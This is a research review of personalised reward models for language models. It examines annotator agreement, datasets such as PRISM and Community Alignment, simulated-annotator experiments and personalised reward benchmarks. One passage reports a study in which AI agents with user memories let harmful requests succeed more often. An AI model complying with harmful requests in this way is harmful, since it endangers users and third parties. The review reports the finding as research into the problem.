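Agreement figures also depend on how researchers treat ties and chance. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), several annotators judged the same 120 pairs, and 63 percent of their disagreements set a tie against a definite choice. Counting only definite choices would remove most of the disagreement. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a dataset on how AI agents handle private information, annotators agreed on preferences 78 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.61. They agreed almost as often, 76 percent, on whether a response left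 out something necessary, but kappa was only 0.12. They marked just 16.5 percent of responses as omitting anything, so two people labelling at random at that rate would agree 72 percent of the time.

Researchers sometimes treat disagreement as a sign of poor work. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* dropped one of its six annotators, who agreed with the others less (0.49) than they agreed among themselves (0.56). This person may have been careless or may have had consistent but unusual tastes, and the agreement scores don't show which. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) cites a study in which practitioners could not distinguish minority opinions from noise, and adds that an outlying annotator may know more about the matter than the rest. Dropping such annotators before testing a global model removes the people it is most likely to fail.

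### PRISM and Community Alignment

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) can't be used to calculate an ordinary agreement rate, because its participants wrote their own prompts. The 1,500 participants were English speakers born in 75 countries, who also answered a survey about their backgrounds and values. Each was asked to hold two conversations on any subject, two about their values and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four of 21 language models answered the opening prompt, and the one the participant rated highest continued the conversation, giving two answers at each turn. These later answers were more alike than the opening ones and their ratings were closer together, so it is probably harder to predict which one a participant preferred.

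Some participants happened to ask nearly the same question. For example, seven religious and seven irreligious people asked whether God exists. Kirk and colleagues found that people's preferences still differed when the prompt was effectively the same. They also found that the most popular model for the US sample had only a 45 percent chance of being a participant's top choice in an opening turn. This rules out a single model that most people prefer most of the time, but the 45 percent figure reflects chance variation in the models' answers and inconsistent ratings as well as differences in taste.

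*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Annotators chose the best of four responses, first to prompts that the researchers supplied and then to their own, and were told to follow only their personal opinion. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 sets of responses. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, compared with 19 in PRISM. The researchers removed more than 350 people for failing quality checks, which used attention tests and written explanations rather than agreement with others.

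In a separate survey of 15,000 people, 3,000 from each of five countries, participants chose among an ordinary response from Llama 3.3 and three responses that the researchers had picked to express different values. Americans chose the ordinary response 61 percent of the time and Indians 35 percent. Two Americans picked at random would therefore choose the same response at least 42 percent of the time, even if the rest of Americans' choices were split evenly among the other three. If everyone chose at random, the figure would be 25 percent.

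### When the responses are too alike

The same survey suggests that ordinary datasets may understate how much people disagree. Zhang, Milli and colleagues placed people and 21 language models on two scales from research on world values. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from valuing physical and economic security to valuing self-expression. People in every country varied widely on both scales, but the models' English responses clustered at the secular and self-expressive end. Only 41 percent of people fell within the range the models covered.

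This affects what a preference dataset can record, because someone who would like a religious answer to a question about grief can't choose one if all the responses on offer are secular. When the researchers sampled four responses from a model in the usual way, the set contained a traditional response only 15 percent of the time on average. Asking the model to write all four at once and represent diverse values raised this to 60 percent. They call the technique negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. They used it to build Community Alignment.

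They also tested whether the choice of responses affects what a model can learn. An automatic judge always chose the more traditional response to PRISM prompts, and the researchers trained a small Llama model on its choices. The trained model was more traditional than the untrained one in 56 percent of comparisons when the judge chose between PRISM's original responses, and in 81 percent when it chose between the more varied ones. The judge followed the same rule both times, so the original pairs had offered too few chances to apply it.

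A global reward model can be accurate on ordinary pairs because those pairs rarely touch on what people disagree about. But the 41 percent figure probably overstates the problem, because it leaves out every case in which a participant chose the ordinary response, as Americans did most of the time. Pairs designed to differ in values may also involve more conflict than ordinary chatbot use.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared automatic scores with human ratings on 500 pairs of responses. The rank correlation between one large reward model's scores and the human ratings was 0.25 for all the pairs but only 0.11 for the 65 percent on which raters disagreed most. Part of the drop may be arithmetical, because average ratings lie closer together when people disagree, which leaves less variation for a model to predict.

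### Asking the same people twice

Very few recent studies have asked the same people twice which response they prefer from the same pair. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) repeated pairs after a delay with the order reversed and found that annotators were highly consistent. However, they were rating how similar the responses were, which may well be easier to do consistently than choosing a favourite.

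*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) retested preferences. Participants compared two answers to a question from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to personal memories and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68 percent of the time. The figure was 74 percent when they had first called their choice "much better" and 59 percent when they had called it "slightly better". The researchers had selected pairs that differed substantially, so the inconsistency is not explained by the answers being too similar. But a later verdict of "about the same" counted as a mismatch, so reversals may have been rarer than these figures suggest.

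Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, distinguish two reasons people answer inconsistently. Some have no real opinion and answer only because someone asked. Others form a preference on the spot, using whatever considerations come to mind. A personalised model can learn nothing from the first group's answers, but the second group's may contain a weak preference, as when someone picks the same response in 75 percent of contexts. In two datasets, including PRISM, the researchers found that inconsistency was systematic rather than random. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of prompts.

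Ghafouri and colleagues also point out that a consistent choice may not mean what researchers think it means. One annotator may always read "helpful" as "informative" and another as "emotionally supportive". Both would answer consistently if retested, and a personalised model could learn to predict each annotator's choices, but a clearer question might have removed the disagreement.

### The room for personalisation in one dataset

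The retest gives an estimate of the room for personalisation, which is the gap between a global model's accuracy and the ceiling. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* trained a global model on the "much better" choices, and it was 72.8 percent accurate on people absent from the training data. Annotators' self-consistency on such choices was 73.9 percent, which puts the ceiling between 73.9 and 84.6 percent and leaves 1 to 12 points of room for personalisation.

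The model is not purely global, because some of its inputs describe how each response uses the person's memories. But it weighs those inputs the same way for everyone and has none of the test participants' past choices, so the remaining room for improvement is roughly what learning their individual tastes could add. This estimate is very uncertain because it rests on 46 repeated choices. Even if those choices are independent, a 95 percent interval for self-consistency runs from about 61 to 87 percent. The room for improvement could be as much as 20 points at the top of that interval, and there might be none at the bottom.

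The room for improvement also depends on the choice of global model. Existing reward models, which also received the memories, averaged 58.8 percent on the same task, which would leave room for 15 to 26 points of improvement. Training one shared set of weights on suitable data gained 14 of those points. When a personalised model is compared with a poorly fitted global one, the gains attributed to personalisation can therefore include some that a better global model would also have made.

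For most datasets, nobody can even estimate how much personalisation could improve accuracy. Dong and colleagues, who proposed measuring this, list annotators' self-consistency on TL;DR as unknown and suggest that it is probably no higher than 0.9. The majority label there matches each of five prolific annotators' choices 81 to 87 percent of the time. If 0.9 is the ceiling on accuracy, personalisation could therefore add only 3 to 9 points for these annotators over a model that perfectly predicts the majority label. If 0.9 is instead the share of choices people repeat, the ceiling could be as high as 95 percent and the gain as large as 14 points.

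The same uncertainty makes a low score hard to interpret. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, report accuracy of about 67 percent for a global model on Community Alignment. If the dataset's annotators repeated 68 percent of their choices, like the ten people in the retest, the room for improvement would be between 1 and 13 points. If they repeated 90 percent, it would be between 23 and 28 points.

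## Experiments with simulated users and a few prolific annotators

Researchers who simulate their annotators know exactly what each one prefers and can choose how much the annotators disagree. A simulated annotator can also judge every pair in a dataset and give the same answer each time, so the highest possible accuracy is 100 percent and the room for personalisation is easy to measure. Dong and colleagues compared eight methods on two datasets with simulated annotators and one with real people. Most of the methods were built on Llama-2-7B, a language model Meta released in 2023.

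Two of the eight methods do not personalise. One is an existing reward model with no further training, and the other is a global model trained on the annotators' merged labels. The other six are a separate model for each annotator, a single model that receives an annotator identifier, the embedding method of Li and colleagues, VPL, GPO and a retrieval method. The retrieval method finds the annotator's choices on the three most similar prompts and gives them to a language model, which predicts the new choice.

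### How each dataset makes its annotators

For the P-SOUPS dataset, introduced in *Personalized Soups* (2023), Jang, Kim and colleagues wrote three pairs of opposed instructions. The first pair asks for a response that a primary school pupil could follow or one that only a PhD student in the field could, the second for brevity or full background, and the third for a witty, friendly tone or an unfriendly one. A language model wrote responses to suit the instructions, and GPT-4 chose between them, judging by one instruction at a time. Jang and colleagues combine the instructions into eight types of person, but Dong and colleagues' statistics list six annotators, presumably one for each instruction.

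To build the Personal-LLM dataset, Zollo, Siah and colleagues (*PersonalLLM*, 2024) collected answers to 10,402 open-ended prompts from eight strong language models and scored them with ten existing reward models. They expected the reward models to agree when one answer is plainly bad but to differ over several good ones. Dong and colleagues treat eight reward models as annotators and count the response each one scores higher as its preference. Every simulated annotator in this dataset is therefore a global reward model trained on many people's choices.

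The annotators in TL;DR are real people. Dong and colleagues used the five who had compared the most summaries, as *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) had done. That paper also cut each annotator's data to the size of the smallest contribution among the five, so that nobody dominated. People who label tens of thousands of summaries have had a lot of practice with the researchers' instructions, and they may well agree with each other more than ordinary readers would.

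| Dataset | Annotators | Contested pairs | Strongly contested pairs | Majority-vote accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6 style instructions | 100% | 98% | 51–59% |
| Personal-LLM | 8 reward models | 87% | 16% | 33–93% |
| TL;DR | 5 people | 49% | 27% | 81–87% |

A pair is contested if any annotator disagrees with the others, and strongly contested if at least 30 percent of annotators disagree with the majority.

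### What a global model can achieve before training starts

If all the annotators judge the same pairs, no global model can have a higher average accuracy than their average majority-vote accuracy, which can be calculated from the table without training a model.

On P-SOUPS, the highest accuracy a global model can reach is somewhere between 51 and 59 percent, even with more data or a larger model. If the two annotators in each pair with opposed instructions always choose opposite responses, the six votes split three to three, and any prediction is right for exactly half the annotators.

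On Personal-LLM, one or two of the eight annotators dissent on 71 percent of pairs and three or four on another 16 percent, which limits a single model's average accuracy to somewhere between 74 and 85 percent. A model that always predicted the majority's choice would be right for Annotator 8 only 33 percent of the time. Annotator 8 is also in the minority on about three quarters of the contested pairs, so the 87 percent rate of disagreement depends heavily on one unusual reward model. That model may have learned from people with uncommon tastes, or it may just be worse than the other seven.

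On TL;DR the limit is about 85 percent, if all five people judged each pair. That is weaker agreement than it appears, because each person's own vote helps to decide the majority, and five people choosing at random would match their majority 69 percent of the time. Even five people with identical preferences would produce the TL;DR figures if they chose at random on 42 percent of pairs and made mistakes on about 4 percent of the rest. In that case no model, global or personalised, could be more than 77 percent accurate.

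### Average accuracy

The results below are for the largest training sets, which had between 35,000 and 100,000 pairs.

| Method | P-SOUPS | Personal-LLM | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model, no further training | 51% | 62% | 65% |
| Global model | 49% | 74% | 64% |
| Separate model for each annotator | 80% | 86% | 62% |
| Li and colleagues' embeddings | 86% | 88% | 68% |
| VPL | 62% | 74% | 64% |
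| GPO | 51% | 81% | 59% |
| Identifier before the prompt | 50% | 72% | 61% |
| Retrieved past choices | 48% | 51% | 49% |

Dong and colleagues report differences of up to 36 percent between methods when annotators strongly disagree. On P-SOUPS, the embedding method beat the global model by 37 points, and the global model did no better than chance, which was arithmetically unavoidable. Several personalised methods also failed there, and the model that received an identifier apparently learned not to use it.

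The embedding method also needed more data than separate models did. With 1,000 training pairs from P-SOUPS, it reached only 55 percent accuracy, against 74 percent for separate models, but it overtook them at 10,000 pairs. A shared model has to learn how the annotators differ before it can use what they have in common, whereas a separate model has only one consistent set of preferences to learn.

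On TL;DR, the only dataset with human annotators, every method except retrieval scored between 59 and 68 percent. The embedding method was 4 points better than the global model, and separate models were 2 points worse. Dong and colleagues attribute these small differences to the annotators' agreement with one another. That is probably part of the reason, but the models also learned very little from this dataset. An existing reward model that wasn't trained on these annotators' choices beat the global model, which was trained on 35,000 of their labeled pairs. The best score was 17 points below what a model would get by always predicting the majority's choice. Models this weak at predicting shared preferences would probably miss individual ones as well.

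### Accuracy for each annotator

Dong and colleagues also report accuracy for each of the eight annotators in Personal-LLM. The global model was 73 to 86 percent accurate for six of them, 58 percent for annotator 7 and 35 percent for annotator 8. Its average accuracy of 72 percent does not show that it was worse than chance for annotator 8.

A separate model raised accuracy for annotator 8 to 71 percent, and GPO raised it to 81 percent. The embedding method had the best average accuracy of the personalised models but reached only 57 percent for this annotator, which is lower than the 65 percent that reversing all the global model's predictions would have given. Part of the embedding method's training loss leaves out who the annotator is, and this may pull its predictions towards the majority.

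GPO did well for annotator 8 but poorly for some others. For annotator 2, it was 46 percent accurate, compared with 82 percent for the global model. Separate models were also slightly less accurate than the global model for two annotators. The embedding method was more accurate than the global model for seven of the eight annotators and equally accurate for the other.

VPL's accuracy matched the global model's to the percentage point for every annotator. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a failure that could cause this. A penalty in training keeps VPL's hidden summary of an annotator's choices close to random noise. In the paper's experiments, the summary drifted until it matched the noise, and replacing it with a random one barely changed the predictions. A VPL model in this state is effectively a global model.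 But two separately trained models would rarely have the same accuracy for all eight annotators, so a copying error in the table is also possible.

*PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) later found similar results on Personal-LLM. A baseline trained with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss was 83 percent accurate overall, 88 percent for annotators with common preferences and 57 percent for those with rare ones. Li and colleagues' method raised accuracy for annotators with rare preferences to 70 percent, but VPL lowered it to 50 percent and GPO to 34 percent. GPO was the best method for Dong and colleagues' minority annotator and the worst in this comparison, so I would not choose a method for minorities based on either result.

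Zhao and colleagues blame the training data. The loss sums over everybody's choices, so common preferences shape a personalised model more than rare ones do, even when the model's input identifies the annotator. To correct this, they train a specialist model for each group and then train a single model to reproduce the specialists' score differences. The single model reached 75 percent accuracy for annotators with rare preferences and 91 percent for the others. A personalised model can therefore fail annotators with rare preferences, as a global one can, and its pooled accuracy can hide the failure.

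### The cost to safety and reasoning

Dong and colleagues also tested whether training a reward model on people's tastes makes it worse in other respects. They took a reward model that did well on RewardBench, a collection of response pairs in which one response is agreed to be better, and trained it further on each dataset. They report losses of up to 20 percent on safety and reasoning, which they call a "personalisation tax".

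Their own figures suggest a different name for it.

| Training | Safety | Reasoning | Ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 84% | 96% |
| P-SOUPS, global | 70% | 58% | 65% |
| P-SOUPS, separate models | 82% | 77% | 76% |
| Personal-LLM, global | 83% | 75% | 91% |
| Personal-LLM, separate models | 88% | 83% | 94% |
| TL;DR, global | 87% | 83% | 95% |
| TL;DR, separate models | 93% | 84% | 97% |

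The global model scored lower than the separate models in every case. Further training on these datasets lowered scores, and personalising the model reduced the loss. One plausible reason is that P-SOUPS gives a global model contradictory labels, which erode what it had learned without teaching it anything new. Training on P-SOUPS lowered the separate models' safety scores by 10 points, which should worry developers, but it lowered the global model's by 22.

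Better evidence that personalisation itself can harm comes from a different kind of system. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) compared AI agents that remember a user with the same agents without a memory. In most categories, harmful requests succeeded more often against the agents with memories, even though the memories were harmless. The effect was largest when the agent retrieved detailed memories. These agents get information about the user through their prompts, so the result may not extend to a reward model that learns from choices.

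### New annotators

Most of these methods assume that an annotator's choices were in the training data. Dong and colleagues tested new annotators in Personal-LLM, using 30, 100 or 300 pairs from each. The global model, which used none of these pairs, was 74 percent accurate. Using the model of the most similar existing annotator gave 73 to 75 percent, and fine-tuning the global model on the new annotator's pairs lowered its accuracy to 71 to 73 percent. GPO reached 83 percent with 30 pairs and 85 percent with 100, the same as a separate model trained on the full dataset.

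So 30 pairs can be enough, but only one of the three ways of using them worked, and it worked on annotators who never contradict themselves. Most people on Chatbot Arena or PRISM provide fewer than 30 pairs.

### Varying the amount of disagreement

Barreto and colleagues built simulated annotators whose disagreement they could adjust. They defined 13 measurable features of a response, such as its length, its share of adverbs and how many of its words also occur in the prompt. Each annotator likes or dislikes each feature. Liked features add to a response's score, disliked ones subtract from it, and the annotator prefers the response with the higher score. The probability of liking any given feature is $p$. At $p=0.5$, any set of tastes is as likely as its exact opposite, so no global model can beat chance. As $p$ approaches 1, the annotators come to like the same features.

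Like LoRe and PReF, their personalised model, the reward-feature model, is a weighted sum of shared reward functions. It had to learn those functions from choices, without access to the 13 features. The researchers trained it on 20 to 100 annotators, using pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset, then fitted the weights for 500 new annotators from a few choices each. In the standard setting, with 60 training annotators and $p=0.7$, the global model was 62.6 percent accurate for the new annotators. The personalised model's accuracy depended on the number of choices from each new annotator.

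| Choices from the new annotator | Accuracy of the personalised model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 3 | 57.5% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

With five choices or fewer, the global model predicted better, even though the population was designed to disagree and the annotators made no mistakes. The global model had also learned nearly everything it could. If the 13 features vary independently and by similar amounts, a perfect predictor of the majority would be correct about 63 percent of the time.

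Personalisation helped more as $p$ fell towards 0.5, because the global model became less accurate while the accuracy of personalised models with at least 32 shared functions hardly changed. It also helped more when there were more training annotators. Barreto and colleagues kept the number of examples per annotator roughly constant, so the runs with more annotators also had more training in total, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

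Other ways of adapting to the new annotators did badly with ten choices from each. Refitting only the last layer of the global model gave no real improvement, at 62.9 percent. This suggests that a model trained without knowing who chose what does not learn the features on which people differ. A more flexible design from *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* scored between 52 and 55 percent, probably because it had too many parameters to fit. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two leading language models of 2024, did no better than chance when the researchers put the ten choices in the prompt, though today's models might well do better.

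The researchers also used each reward model to pick the best of up to 40 responses to each prompt. The simulated annotators preferred the personalised model's pick more often than the global model's, and the gap grew with the number of responses.

In another experiment, existing reward models stood in for annotators, as in Personal-LLM. Their choices agreed so often that Barreto and colleagues removed every pair on which two or fewer of them differed from the majority. On the remaining pairs, the personalised model usually matched or beat the global one when given 50 choices from a reward model not used in training. In Dong and colleagues' version of Personal-LLM, only 16 percent of pairs would have passed this filter. The result applies to the most disputed pairs, and any gain across all pairs would be smaller.

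### How far this carries over to people

These experiments show that when annotators disagree often and consistently, a global model fails some or all of them, and a personalised model with enough data predicts their choices much better. A simulation can't show whether real people disagree in this way, because the researchers choose how much the simulated users disagree.

Inconsistent choices by annotators would shrink the gains but not remove them. If the TL;DR labellers all had the same preferences, their 73 percent agreement could be explained by each choosing against those preferences 16 percent of the time. If the P-SOUPS annotators made errors at the same rate, the 37-point gap between the embedding method and the global model would fall to about 25 points on the test pairs, and somewhat further because noisy choices are harder to learn from.

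The amount of real disagreement matters more. Two P-SOUPS annotators picked at random agree on roughly 41 to 47 percent of pairs, which is less than the 50 percent expected by chance. In Barreto and colleagues' standard setting, the figure is about 55 percent, on the same assumptions about the features as before. Personal-LLM looks more realistic, with agreement between 60 and 74 percent. But its annotators are perfectly consistent, so whenever they disagree, their preferences differ, which happens on 26 to 40 percent of pairs. Two people who agree on 73 percent of pairs and repeat 82 percent of their own choices have opposite preferences on only 14 percent of pairs.

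Zollo and colleagues do not claim that their simulated annotators closely resemble people. On opinion surveys, the spread of the simulated annotators' answers matched the American public's better than that of any language model in an earlier study. But a simulation can match the population as a whole while getting individuals wrong. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 530 people from the PRISM dataset to talk to four language models and rank them, and had GPT-4o play each person using that person's profile. The simulated rankings reproduced the models' overall popularity almost perfectly, with a correlation of at least 0.98. But even when GPT-4o was given the person's own conversations, it identified their favourite model only 40 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. The people's own ratings matched their stated favourite 69 percent of the time.

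Simulations are still useful for testing methods because researchers know each simulated annotator's true preferences, as in the synthetic control that Eldagla and colleagues include. A method that can't recover preferences in a simulation is unlikely to recover them from real people, who supply fewer choices and sometimes change their minds.

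## Benchmarks that isolate personal preference

A reward-model benchmark is a fixed set of prompts and responses that researchers use to compare models. In most benchmarks, one response to each prompt is better for practically everyone, because the others contain an error, ignore an instruction or are unsafe. A global reward model can do well on these benchmarks without handling any disagreement between people. In 2026, two groups of researchers published benchmarks in which all the responses are good by design and the right choice depends on what a particular person wants.

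### How Personalized RewardBench makes its pairs

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) draws on LaMP-QA, a dataset of questions taken from people's posts, along with their earlier posts. (PersonalRewardBench, by Ryan and colleagues, is a different benchmark made of recorded human choices.) It uses 2,830 questions, each from a different person, about arts and entertainment, lifestyle and personal development, or society and culture. Each question comes with about five criteria, based on needs the person had stated. The criteria are mostly topics the answer should cover, so "preference" here concerns content more than style.

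Gemini-3-Flash, a Google language model, wrote both responses to each question. Each prompt included the question, up to ten of the person's earlier posts and the list of criteria, and limited the answer to 100 words. The prompt for the chosen response described the criteria as things the person expected to see, while the prompt for the rejected response described them as things the person did not want and told the model to avoid them.

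Five people then divided up the questions and rated both responses to each from 1 to 5. If they found fault with a response, it was rewritten using their comments. The ranges below cover the average ratings for the three subject areas.

| Rating | Chosen responses | Rejected responses |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 4.94–4.99 | 4.55–4.72 |
| Relevance | 4.97–4.99 | 4.50–4.63 |
| Helpfulness | 4.89–4.97 | 4.30–4.55 |
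| Meeting the person's criteria | 4.84–4.93 | 1.44–1.49 |

The rejected responses scored lower than the chosen ones on every general measure, by up to 0.67 points for helpfulness, although the difference on the criteria was much larger. These scores conflict with Ma and colleagues' conclusion that the two responses are equally good in general and differ only in how well they suit the person. A reward model without information about the person therefore has some basis for scoring the chosen response higher. However, the criteria may have influenced the raters' judgments of helpfulness, in which case the true difference in quality is smaller.

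The people who posted the questions never saw either response. The benchmark assumes they would prefer the one that covers their criteria. This is plausible, but the benchmark doesn't record anyone's actual choice.

### An example about a PhD

In one item, a doctoral student asks, "Bored with PhD - should I tell my supervisor?" The student's earlier posts describe combining several disciplines, losing interest in the research and often asking the supervisor for guidance. The criteria are the effect of the supervisor's guidance on motivation, a comparison of the proposed methods, communication with the supervisor, a possible middle ground, and the effect on productivity and data collection.

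The chosen response recommends talking openly with the supervisor and proposing a new direction instead of just admitting to boredom. It suggests a method that favours the newest of the three disciplines. The rejected response attributes the boredom to stale material and recommends moving towards the same discipline or towards computing. It uses the student's history well but doesn't address whether to tell the supervisor.

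Most readers would pick the chosen response without knowing anything about the student, because it answers the question. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that personal criteria overlap with ordinary good advice in this way, and they use this to explain why models with no information about the person do better than chance. They took the first item in its subject area rather than searching for a suitable one, so such overlap may well be common.

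### Accuracy without information about the person

Ma and colleagues normally gave reward models the question and the responses but not the person's earlier posts. They tested scalar reward models, which score each response separately, and generative ones, language models that read both responses and write which is better.

The highest accuracy in any subject area was 75.94 percent, by Gemini-3-Flash on lifestyle questions. Its accuracy over all 2,830 pairs works out to 74.8 percent, compared with about 71 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 68 percent for GPT-5.1. Newer models may do better. A model that identified the right response in half of the pairs and guessed on the rest would score about 75 percent.

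Five of the six scalar models scored between 60 and 75 percent in every subject area, while the sixth, the smallest InternLM2 model, scored between 48 and 59 percent. Larger models were not reliably better. Between the smallest and largest versions, accuracy over all pairs rose from 66 to 70 percent in the R3 family of generative models but fell from 66 to 64 percent in the related mR3 family.

When Gemini-3-Flash received the criteria as well, its accuracy rose to between 97.78 and 99.09 percent, depending on the subject. The benchmark's labels are therefore consistent, and random noise can't explain the lower scores. But this accuracy is a poor estimate of what a personalised reward model could achieve, because Gemini-3-Flash was checking for the same criteria it had used to write both responses. A real system would have to infer the criteria from the person's earlier posts, which may not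 show what they want from the answer to a new question.

Ma and colleagues attribute the remaining gap of more than 20 points to personal preferences, but some of it may be ordinary error. In the PhD example, the rejected response doesn't answer the question, so a model that ranks it higher is wrong for any user.

Ma and colleagues also tested whether style alone could identify the chosen response. A simple classifier that used only the frequencies of common words such as "the" and "of" was right 61 to 65 percent of the time. Another, which used measures such as length and punctuation, was right 62 to 65 percent of the time. Ma and colleagues read these results as evidence against a stylistic shortcut, but the classifiers were nearly as accurate as several of the reward models. The comparison somewhat favors the classifiers, since they were trained on other pairs from the same benchmark.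 Still, their accuracy shows that the chosen and rejected responses differ in style as well as in content.

A test in which another language model reworded every response provides better evidence against a shortcut. The accuracy of the six scalar models changed by no more than 2.1 points. However, the accuracies listed for the original wording in this test don't always match the main results, so the figures need checking. For the largest Skywork model, this test lists 62.0 percent, while the main results give an average of 68.5 percent.

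### The same models on general benchmarks

*RewardBench* (2024), the general test that Dong and colleagues used, has two responses to each prompt. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) made the task harder by giving most prompts one correct response and three incorrect ones, so guessing scores about 25 percent instead of 50. They also removed subjective matters and some other contested categories from the safety questions, to avoid favoring one view of how a model should behave. By design, benchmarks of this kind exclude much of what people disagree about.

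*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports the six scalar models' scores on both benchmarks and their accuracy on about 16,000 choices that people made on Chatbot Arena. The last column below combines the three subject areas in Personalized RewardBench, weighted by their number of pairs. Model sizes are in billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

| Model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | Chatbot Arena choices | Personalized RewardBench |
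|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2, 1B | 89.9% | 64.3% | 66.6% | 67.3% |
| Skywork-V2, 3B | 93.0% | 74.7% | 69.1% | 67.3% |
| Skywork-V2, 8B | 96.4% | 84.1% | 77.3% | 68.8% |
| InternLM2, 1.8B | 82.0% | 39.0% | 57.3% | 54.9% |
| InternLM2, 7B | 87.6% | 53.4% | 62.1% | 71.4% |
| InternLM2, 20B | 90.2% | 56.3% | 61.0% | 66.1% |

InternLM, which develops the InternLM2 models, gives RewardBench scores about one point lower than these.

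The Skywork models provide the clearest comparison. From the smallest model to the largest, accuracy rises by 20 points on RewardBench 2 and 11 points on Chatbot Arena choices, but by only 1.4 points on Personalized RewardBench, a gain that could easily be due to chance.

The way Liu and colleagues built their training data may be part of the reason. Language models classed 74 percent of their labelled pairs as low in controversy, and human annotators followed written guidelines for each pair instead of choosing by personal taste. Liu and colleagues warn that this approach may miss minority preferences and that a single reward model may not capture the full range of what people want.

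The 7B InternLM2 model has the best score of the six models on Personalized RewardBench but only the fifth best on both general benchmarks. RewardBench 2 and Personalized RewardBench have different chance levels, so their scores are easier to compare as a share of the distance between guessing and a perfect score. The largest Skywork model covers about 79 percent of that distance on RewardBench 2 and 38 percent on Personalized RewardBench. For the 7B InternLM2 model, the figures are 38 and 43 percent, so Personalized RewardBench is not harder for every model.

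A fall from above 90 percent on RewardBench to around 70 percent on Personalized RewardBench is also less alarming than it looks, because the same models are 57 to 77 percent accurate on ordinary choices from Chatbot Arena. Those choices were not selected to isolate personal preference. Part of the shortfall on Chatbot Arena comes from people's inconsistency, whereas much of the shortfall on Personalized RewardBench may come from missing information.

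### Giving the models information about the person

A reward model that receives only the question and the responses is like the player in Barreto and colleagues' game who must choose before meeting the person. Its accuracy depends both on how well it judges responses and on how much its input indicates about the person's preferences. Ma and colleagues therefore also tried adding the person's earlier posts to the prompt.

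Reward models became less accurate when Ma and colleagues gave them the person's earlier posts. They think this is because general reward models are trained only on prompts and responses, and haven't been trained to infer what someone wants from old posts. They then trained a separate language model, called a planner, to predict the person's criteria from the question and the earlier posts. When they gave reward models these predicted criteria instead of the posts, accuracy returned to its original level and often rose above it.

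This suggests that the form of the information matters, and that raw history may be worse than none. It is weaker evidence that the history itself helps, because the planner also received the question. In the PhD example, it could have inferred from the question alone that the student wanted advice about talking to the supervisor. Researchers would need to test a planner that receives only the question to tell whether the history helps, but the experiment compares the planner only with using the raw posts and using no profile.

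It is also unclear whether the generative models received each person's earlier posts in the main results. Ma and colleagues say they withheld these posts by default, but their printed prompt for these models includes a space for the posts and asks which response best fits the person's past preferences. This uncertainty doesn't affect the scalar models' scores.

Reward models designed for personalisation did no better than general ones. Ma and colleagues trained versions of GPO, VPL, PAL and SynthesizeMe on Chatbot Arena choices and compared them with an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. With an 8B Llama model as the base and no profile at test time, GPO and VPL were about 65 percent accurate over all pairs, the Bradley-Terry model was 59 percent accurate, and PAL was close to chance. With a 3B Llama base, the Bradley-Terry model reached 70.5 percent, higher than any personalised method at either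 size.

Adding a profile of the person improved 12 of the 15 results for the 8B models, but it lowered the 3B Bradley-Terry model's accuracy to 68.6 percent. These comparisons don't fully isolate the profile's effect, because the Bradley-Terry model "without" a profile still received some context about the user, according to the method description.

The personalised methods may still work despite this result. Several of them normally learn from a number of choices by the same person, but here each person has only one question, so Ma and colleagues had to replace the missing choices with text about the person. For PAL, they added a network that predicts someone's preferences from five recent posts, which is much harder than fitting them to recorded choices. The training data also came from chatbot conversations, while the test questions came from people's posts.

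Personalized RewardBench has one question per person, so it also can't measure accuracy for each annotator. It can show that a model often misses personal criteria, but not that it repeatedly fails the same people.

### Following a preference stated in the prompt

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) puts the person's preference into the prompt, so a reward model needs no other information about the person. The benchmark contains 1,097 tasks in chat, writing, reasoning and safety. For each task, a language model wrote four responses with roughly the same content but different styles. The styles vary in formality, length, technical language, objectivity and structure, each with five levels. Any two styles for the same task differ by at least eight levels in total.

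A language model then read all four responses and wrote a new prompt for each one, describing a situation where that response would fit best. Its instructions were not to name the style directly. Zhou and Li added two paraphrases of every prompt, for a total of 12 prompts per task.

One task asks for a definition of armed robbery. In one version of the prompt, the person needs a precise definition for legal documents, so the right response is short and formal. In another, the person has to explain the crime to teenagers at a community safety workshop, so the right response is long and conversational. Some prompts are more direct than instructed, such as one that asks for just the basics without legal jargon.

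This design has an advantage over Personalized RewardBench because a reward model that ignores the stated preference can't score above 50 percent by favoring responses of higher general quality. Each response is the right one for its own prompts and a wrong one for the prompts written for the other three, so a model that always ranked the four responses in the same order would be right in exactly half of the pairwise comparisons.

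A version of Skywork-V2 built on the 8B Qwen3 model had the highest pairwise accuracy of the 24 model configurations tested on RMGAP, at 69.97 percent. Liu and colleagues report that the same model scored 93.7 percent on RewardBench and 78.2 percent on RewardBench 2. On RMGAP, its accuracy was 73 percent for chat and 66 percent for reasoning, where responses have less room to differ in style. Accuracy was lower when the task was to choose the best of all four responses.

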